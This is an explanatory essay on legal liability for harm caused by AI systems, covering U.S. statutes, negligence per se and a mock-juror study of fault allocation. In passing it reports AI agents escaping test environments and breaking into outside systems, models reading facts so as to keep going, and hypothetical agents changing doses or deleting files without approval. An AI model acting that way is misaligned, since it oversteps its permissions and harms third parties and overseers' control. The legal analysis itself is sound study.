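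Colorado's new law would not have applied to the break-ins of 2026, which involved no decision about a consumer. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI could delay it.

### The AI LEAD Act and the frontier laws

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill that Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September, would give victims considerably more recourse. Individuals could sue an AI developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be strictly liable for such a defect.

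Unlike the European product directive, the bill counts financial loss as harm. It also defines a system's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could hardly argue that nobody had designed the behaviour that caused the injury. But a claimant alleging a bad design would normally have to prove that the risk was foreseeable and that a reasonable alternative would have reduced it. The bill would probably not help Hugging Face, because the only private parties it allows to sue are individuals, even though its headings refer to harm to businesses. Its main tests also apply to a product as it is when the developer sells or distributes it.

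The bill gained cosponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation. It was apparently still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in early December.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how they assess and control catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require frameworks from developers with annual revenue above $500 million and give them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's law takes effect at the same time, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the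 first state law to require independent annual audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

In California and New York, the state can seek penalties for a breach, but the laws do not let victims sue. The duties are also unusual because the developer writes much of their content. The legislature requires the developer to explain its precautions but mostly does not decide which ones are good enough.

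### Frameworks and standards as evidence of care

A victim may still be able to use a published framework in an ordinary negligence claim. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that staff will monitor what agents write during hacking tests, but the staff do not, and an agent shuts down a hospital's computers. The promise is evidence that the developer knew of the danger and thought monitoring was practical. It does not prove negligence, because the developer may have promised more than reasonable care requires. Treating every broken promise as negligence would also encourage developers to promise as little as possible.

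Courts treat technical standards with similar caution. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed reported cases about technologies from railways to digital platforms and found that complying with a standard almost never decides a case, and that failing to comply is rarely enough by itself. The court asks what the standard is supposed to prove, whether it covers this defendant and this risk, and whether it reflects what people knew at the time, so a standard published in 2027 would be weak evidence of what OpenAI should have known in July 2026. Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge that their survey is fairly small, but the pattern recurs across very different industries.

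Supporters of this view expect AI standards mainly to support expert testimony. Standards usually become important to courts after engineers have years of experience with a technology and its accidents, but AI standards are appearing before much of that experience exists. A court therefore has less reason to assume that following an AI standard is safe.

Even an established rule is often only a minimum. A driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog may still be careless. Geistfeld argues in the *Iowa Law Review* that courts treat rules this way because American judges were setting safety standards before there were many regulators, and seemed unwilling to give up that role when regulators arrived. The AI LEAD Act would keep this approach. A product that broke a safety statute would automatically be defective with respect to the risks the statute addressed, but one that complied might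 still be defective.

### When the law excuses a breach

Violating a statute can prove negligence without a separate inquiry into what was reasonable, which lawyers call negligence per se. Under section 14 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), someone who violates a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute was meant to prevent that type of accident and to protect people like the victim. Filing an incident report late would seldom qualify, because the report comes after the accident. Violating a rule that hacking tests must take place offline would be much more likely to qualify.

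In *Impson v. Structural Metals, Inc.* (1972), the Supreme Court of Texas considered which excuses to accept for violating a statute. A truck driver had tried to overtake a car within 100 feet of an intersection, which a statute prohibited. The car turned left, and the collision killed three people. The driver knew the law and had used the road before, but he had momentarily forgotten where the intersection was. The court held that he had no legally acceptable excuse, only errors of judgment. It reasoned that if ordinary care were always an excuse, the statute would add nothing to ordinary negligence law.

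Section 15 of the current restatement lists five excuses, which are easiest to understand through a hypothetical case involving an AI agent. A law forbids hospitals to let an agent change a patient's dose without a doctor's approval. A hospital tests its agent, restricts its access and checks its records, but the agent doubles a dose without approval and the patient is injured.

The hospital's best excuse is that it took reasonable care in trying to comply. This is close to the argument that the Texas court resisted, because it amounts to saying that the hospital was not negligent. But the statute may change who has to prove what. In California, a breach creates a presumption of negligence. Under the Judicial Council of California's jury instructions, *CACI No. 420. Negligence per se*, the defendant can rebut it by proving that he did what a prudent person who wanted to obey the law would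 have done. The hospital would therefore need to produce its test results and records, and the patient would not have to find out what went wrong inside the agent.

**Reasonable ignorance of the facts** might help the hospital if a supplier's update had removed the approval step without notice. The Texas court gave the similar example of a driver whose tail light goes out without his knowledge. The excuse would be weaker if the hospital could easily have tested the agent after each update.

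Incapacity is unlikely to excuse the hospital. The 1965 restatement used that word without qualification, and the Texas court thought it could include a lack of mental capacity, but Section 15 mentions only childhood, physical disability and physical incapacitation. A power cut that disabled the approval system might be comparable to these, but an agent's failure to understand the rule would not be. In any case, the excuse must apply to the hospital itself, which was not incapacitated.

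The remaining grounds are that the statute was confusing and that obeying it would have been more dangerous than violating it. The hospital could rely on the first if the statute left unclear whether giving the same dose earlier counted as a change. It could rely on the second, which is a justification rather than an excuse, if the patient would have died before a doctor replied.

An agent that misjudged the situation despite knowing the rule, or that lost track of the rule during a long task, would be in much the same position as the truck driver. The hospital would have to rely on its own precautions.

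The result could be different if the legislature imposed the duty on the agent, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, and made the hospital liable for the agent's breaches. The hospital's precautions would then be irrelevant, and the court would ask whether the agent had an excuse. If an outsider had forged the doctor's approval skilfully enough, the agent might be excused, even though the hospital's poor security had let the forgery through. To prevent that result, the legislature would need to give the hospital a duty of its own.

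The same analysis would apply to the 2026 tests if a statute had required developers to run them offline and an escaped agent had injured somebody. Anthropic would plead that it reasonably did not know about the internet connection, and OpenAI would argue that it reasonably tried to comply by making repairs before 7 July. Neither excuse looks strong, for the same reasons as in an ordinary negligence claim, but the victim would avoid much of the argument about whether the attack was foreseeable.

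### Outdated rules and safe harbours

The obvious objection to written duties is that AI changes faster than statutes. Colorado replaced its first AI law before that law ever applied. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that even the term "AI agent" is hard to define legally, since a narrow definition would miss dangerous systems and a broad one would cover far too many.

Fathom, an advocacy group, replies that negligence law has a similar problem. A jury without technical training may have to decide whether a developer chose the right safety tests ten years earlier, and by then other developers will learn little from its decision about what to do. Fathom would have experts keep the standards up to date. This is sensible for technical details, but many of the people who understand AI models best work for the developers, so a legislature would have to ensure that the experts were independent.

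Agents that read the law for themselves could keep up with new statutes, but they could also make mistakes of law on a large scale. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that one judge's unusual ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once, and suggest that a randomly chosen panel of judges should hear such disputes first. They also worry that an agent might adopt an eccentric reading of the law and act on it. As a remedy, they consider having the agent predict what a court would decide if the agent could not bribe the judge or hide the evidence. Anthropic found that its models in the 2026 incidents had interpreted facts in whatever way let them continue, and a model could treat a statute the same way.

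The other objection is that companies may use compliance to avoid liability. Colorado's law expressly provides that compliance is no defence to a breach of other laws, and the AI LEAD Act would let states adopt stronger protections. But federal law can override state duties altogether. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement suggests this may happen even to Colorado's narrower law.

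A legislature could also deliberately create a safe harbour by protecting developers from negligence claims if they meet a standard. Developers would know how to avoid those claims and would have a strong reason to comply. However, a developer that had met the standard would have little legal reason to fix a danger it discovered later. The protection could end when the developer learned of the danger, but courts would then have to decide what the developer knew and when, which is often the hardest question in a negligence case.

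## Who is blamed and who pays: evidence from mock jurors

In an American injury case, the jury often has to divide the fault among everyone involved, and the judge uses the jury's percentages to calculate damages. A jury cannot give an AI agent a share because the agent is not a legal person. But jurors may still think the agent was at fault, and any blame they would have put on it has to go to somebody else. The result is much like vicarious liability if that blame goes to the company behind the agent, but if it goes to the victim, she has to bear that share of the loss herself.

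AB 316, California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy, leaves room for this, because a company can still argue that the user or the victim was partly at fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied where the blame goes by asking 199 Americans to act as jurors. (This is a different group of authors from the one that objects to the word "rogue".)

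### How percentages of fault become money

Suppose a victim loses $100,000 and sues both the deployer of an AI system and the person who used it. States differ over what happens if the victim was partly at fault. Under **comparative negligence**, the court deducts her share, so a victim who was 10% at fault can recover $90,000. Under **contributory negligence**, which Maryland and a few other states still use, a victim who was even 1% at fault recovers nothing. Many states compromise by barring the claim only if her share of fault reaches 50% or 51%. With a 50% bar, a victim who was 49% at fault can recover $51,000, but one who was 50% at fault recovers nothing.

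States also differ over what happens when a defendant cannot pay. Under **proportionate liability**, each defendant owes only its own share, and the victim bears any share that goes unpaid. Under **joint and several liability**, the victim can collect the full amount she is owed from any defendant who was at fault, however slightly. Some states, such as Texas, apply this rule only to a defendant who bears most of the fault.

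The answers of three mock jurors show how much these rules can matter. In a case about a leaked manuscript, each initially put 10% of the fault on the victim, 40% on the deployer, 35% on the user and 15% on the AI system. After learning that the AI could not bear any fault, they reassigned its 15 points in different ways. The table shows what the victim would recover under comparative negligence if the user had no money.

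| Final division (victim / deployer / user) | Proportionate liability | Joint and several liability | Joint and several liability only at 51% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 55 / 35 | $55,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 12 / 47 / 41 | $47,000 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| 25 / 30 / 45 | $30,000 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The first two jurors differ by only eight points on the deployer's share, but under the 51% rule this costs the victim $43,000. Under contributory negligence, she would get nothing from any of the three.

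### Four cases and three rounds

Participants first learned a simplified version of the negligence test and had to pass a quiz on it. Each then judged two of four invented cases, all involving a $100,000 loss that nobody on trial had intended. The researchers wrote the facts to suggest a particular division of fault.

| Case | What happened | Suggested fault (victim / deployer / user) | Answers that blamed the AI |
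|---|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them AI, and posted the recordings. A scammer used one to trick her husband into paying a ransom. | 20 / 0 / 80 | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition ignored the AI's warning to see a doctor, and fasted on a friend's advice. | 50 / 0 / 50 | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which learned passages from it and later repeated them to strangers. | 10 / 45 / 45 | 39.6% |
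| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his slow website, and it deleted files belonging to a neighbour who shared the server. | 50 / 25 / 25 | 37.1% |

In the first round, participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. In the second, they divided it again after learning that the AI could not bear any. In the third, they learned how their percentages would affect the payments, and an on-screen calculator showed the amounts as they typed.

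About 36% of participants put some fault on the AI in at least one case, and 25% of all answers did so. Participants blamed it much more often in the two cases where the deployer had also contributed to the harm. The data loss case most resembles the work of an AI agent. The system deleted order records more than a week old without asking, because it wrongly assumed that nobody needed them. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for failing to check with anyone and put no separate blame on the company, in effect excusing the company because of its machine's mistake. Another gave the AI 35% but treated the mistake as evidence against the company, reasoning that the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it to.

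Seeing AI as human explains little of this. Participants who thought the AI systems they used every day could plan, or could feel pain and pleasure, were at most slightly more inclined to blame the machine.

After the AI was removed, the average answers in the kidnapping and manuscript cases were close to the split the researchers had intended. Participants assigned the victim more of the fault than intended in the weight-loss case (64% instead of 50%) and less in the data loss case (41%).

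### Where the machine's share went

Nguyen and colleagues define "blame leakage" as a shift of the AI's share of the blame to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. They found leakage in 73% or 27% of the answers that had blamed the AI, depending on what they counted as the deployer's proper share.

The higher figure is based on the assumption that the deployer should take over the AI's whole share of the fault. By that measure, blame leaked in 71 of 97 answers: to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23, and to both in 17. The lower figure is based on the assumption that the shares of all three parties should grow in proportion to their existing size. By that measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers: to the user alone in 13, to the victim alone in 10, and to both in three. This count excludes two answers in which the AI had all the fault, because there were no other shares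 to scale up. Both counts ignore very small differences.

In the manuscript example, the juror who ended with 10/55/35 gave the AI's whole share to the deployer, so nothing leaked. The juror who ended with 12/47/41 scaled up the other shares proportionally, which counts as leakage only by the stricter measure. The juror who ended with 25/30/45 reduced the deployer's share and made the victim and the user worse off by either measure.

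Both measures have some basis in law. When an employee is at fault, courts add the employee's share to the employer's. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court treated the employer as 64% at fault, which put it above the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. But when a party at fault is bankrupt, courts usually increase the other parties' shares in proportion. In a 1983 California case, defendants who were 10% and 40% at fault had to pay 20% and 80% of the damages.

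Neither measure shows that jurors made a mistake. On the view that ordinary negligence law is enough, the deployer should be liable only for its own carelessness, and it had done nothing to cause the harm in the kidnapping and weight-loss cases. A juror who blamed the AI in one of those cases would then have been right not to pass that blame to the deployer. But this can explain only part of the result. Going by the rates in the table, only 25 of the 97 answers came from those two cases. Even if blame leaked in all 25, at least 46 of the 71 leaks were in cases where the deployer had contributed to the harm.

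The experiment also had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still an option, so some participants may have changed their answers just because they thought about the case again.

So the company usually pays for some, but often not all, of the blame that people first put on the machine. Even proportional scaling, which the lower figure does not count as leakage, reduces the compensation of a victim who was partly at fault.

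### Whether jurors adjust fault to fit the payment

Jurors may be tempted to assign a victim slightly less fault if they know that a slightly higher share would leave the victim with nothing. In the third round, Nguyen and colleagues randomly assigned a third of participants to rules under which payments vary smoothly with fault. Each of the others learned one rule with a sharp cut-off, such as contributory negligence or joint and several liability.

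Among participants who had learned about a cut-off, only 10 of 258 answers crossed it, nine of them in the victim's favour. In the comparison group, which had not learned about a cut-off, 3 of 131 answers did so. After adjusting for participants' initial answers, learning about a cut-off made a result favourable to the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely. This effect was statistically significant only with all four rules combined.

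The participants who moved a share of fault across a threshold and explained why did not mention the money. Under the 51% rule, one raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51% after assuming that the company had led the user to think the manuscript would be safe, a fact not included in the case. Another lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and called it "a small adjustment". Courts would find such reasoning hard to detect in a real jury.

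The small effect is weaker evidence for some rules than for others. Only 23% of the relevant answers were in the range where the researchers expected contributory negligence to sway people, because most participants either found the victim blameless or put more than 20% of the blame on him. For the 51% rule, the data are compatible with an increase of up to 15 points. Nguyen and colleagues also cite Best and Donohue's comparison of real verdicts, in which juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the blame in states where that would bar the claim. Those states may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that real jurors may respond more than the online ones did.

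The participants read a paragraph about each case and decided alone, whereas real jurors would hear witnesses and lawyers and argue with one another before reaching a verdict. All of the participants had university degrees and experience of online studies, which is not true of most juries. The experiment shows that blame can shift in this way, but its percentages are a poor forecast of what courts will do.

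### Why other experiments give different answers

Earlier studies seem to disagree about whether people blame machines more or less than humans, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in who else was available to blame.

In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) described crashes in which either a person or a machine was driving alone. Participants blamed the machine more than the person for the same mistakes, although they also thought machines were more likely to make them. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard. If so, a company would find it harder to argue that its agent's mistake was reasonable.

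The result reverses when a careless human shares the controls. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which a main driver failed to avoid a pedestrian and a backup driver failed to step in. Participants rated the main driver's blame at 68 out of 100 when both drivers were machines, but at 57 when the backup was human, although the main driver was still a machine and had done the same thing. When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a machine or a human.

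This matters for compensation because the machine's rating averaged the blame people gave to the car and to its manufacturer. Awad and colleagues warn that juries could therefore be too lenient with manufacturers, and that the federal government may have to regulate the safety of such cars instead. Their third experiment, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one person and hitting five, did not show the same effect.

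People may also fail to allow for how hard it is to supervise a machine. Drivers who monitor an automated car tend to lose concentration and need time to take back control. But people blame them for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided, as the title of *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* indicates. A user who has to watch an AI agent for hours could face the same reaction.

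A similar pattern appears in office work. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked people about errors by pairs of bank workers handling loans. Participants held a worker 7 to 14 points more responsible, out of 100, if the worker's partner was an AI system rather than a person, even when they imagined themselves as the worker. This seems to be mainly because they thought the AI had less freedom to decide for itself.

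That explanation implies that an AI system should receive more blame when it chooses the wrongful act. Carro and Lagnado (2026) found this in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In their story, an AI system hacks into bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants gave the user 87 points of blame and the AI 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had decided to hack, participants gave the user 50 and the AI 74. People therefore seem to accept something like a partial excuse for an AI that follows orders.

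The mock jurors were less forgiving when the roles were reversed, giving 87 points to a human who hacked the accounts on an AI's orders. But the comparison is not quite fair to the human, since an AI system has no obvious authority to give anyone orders.

Carro and Lagnado then added a developer that had skipped its safety tests or ignored the results. This reduced the blame on the user but hardly changed the blame on the AI. A user's lawyer would therefore have good reason to show jurors what the developer failed to do.

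People also seem willing to accept mistake as an excuse for a machine. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 participants about a person, a company or a robot that used a fertiliser that could pollute the local groundwater, with or without knowing of the danger. Participants blamed all three much less when the user of the fertiliser had not known. When local people fell ill, they also blamed the robot less than the person or the company, perhaps because serious harm made them look for a responsible human. The robot's story did not include one, so the experiment cannot show who would have received that blame.

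The results also depend on how researchers ask about blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, had participants rate the AI, its developer and its user on separate scales. Participants disagreed about whether it made sense to blame a machine at all, but blaming it did not reduce the blame on the developer. Those who stressed the machine's own role blamed the developer slightly more. In the mock-juror experiment, by contrast, the shares had to add up to 100%, so giving one party more blame meant giving another less. Real juries that divide fault face the same constraint, so the reassuring result from separate scales is a poor guide to their verdicts.

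Who is to blame and who should pay are also separate questions. In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?* (Lima, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues, 2023), 572 people considered 37 cases of harm by machines. They thought both users and developers were legally responsible, but expected developers to pay more. A jury that only fills in percentages of fault cannot express that view directly.

Critics of the word "rogue" fear that such language helps companies avoid responsibility. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave most of their 815 American participants articles that described AI in either human or neutral terms. The wording made no substantial difference to participants' views, including how they ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for harm. But they read general articles, and only once. An investigator's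 account of a particular break-in might have more influence, especially if jurors heard the same description throughout a trial.

### Making careless deployers and users pay for each other

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability whenever two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause an indivisible harm. A victim could collect from the deployer even if the jury had shifted the AI's share of fault to a user with no money. In the manuscript example, the third juror divided the fault 25/30/45, and the proposal would raise the victim's recovery from $30,000 to $75,000.

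Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions, keeping joint and several liability for certain pollution cases although they generally use proportionate liability. The new European product directive also lets a victim collect the full amount from any of the companies liable for the same damage. The proposal fits public attitudes reasonably well, since people tend to blame developers and users together. For that reason, Lima and colleagues suggest joint and several liability as a possible starting point.

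The obvious objection is that a deployer that was 1% at fault might have to pay nearly everything. Nguyen and colleagues concede that this would be hardest on small companies, but think the extra incentive to prevent harm justifies it. Limiting this liability to deployers that were at least 51% at fault would protect those that contributed little to the harm, but would remove most of the benefit, as the table of payments shows.

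A related worry is that jurors would assign a little unwarranted fault to a rich defendant to make it pay. Only two participants who learned about joint and several liability raised the deployer's share from zero, both to 10%. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers did not tell participants which defendants could pay. Judges often exclude evidence of ability to pay from trials too, but real jurors can guess that an AI company has more money than a restaurant owner.

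The proposal also doesn't help when blame moves to the victim, because the court deducts her share before anyone pays. By the stricter measure, blame moved to the victim alone in 24% of the answers that had blamed the AI. A more direct remedy would be to let jurors state the machine's share and have the judge add it to the deployer's, as courts add an employee's share to the employer's. Under joint and several liability, the manuscript victim would then recover $90,000 whichever of the three jurors decided the case. But jurors would need a standard for judging the machine's conduct. Colorado's rule for discrimination cases avoids this by dividing fault only between the developer and the deployer.

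The Hugging Face intrusion shows the limits of the proposal. OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user, so there was no separate user to take on the agents' share. Even if Hugging Face had a valid negligence claim, OpenAI's lawyers could argue that Hugging Face was partly at fault for the security flaws the agents had exploited. In California, which uses comparative negligence, that fault would reduce the damages, and joint and several liability would not restore them. The companies affected by Anthropic's tests might gain more, because they could try to show that both Anthropic and Irregular had been careless about the internet connection. If they succeeded, and if building the exercises counted as using the AI, they could collect the full amount from either firm.
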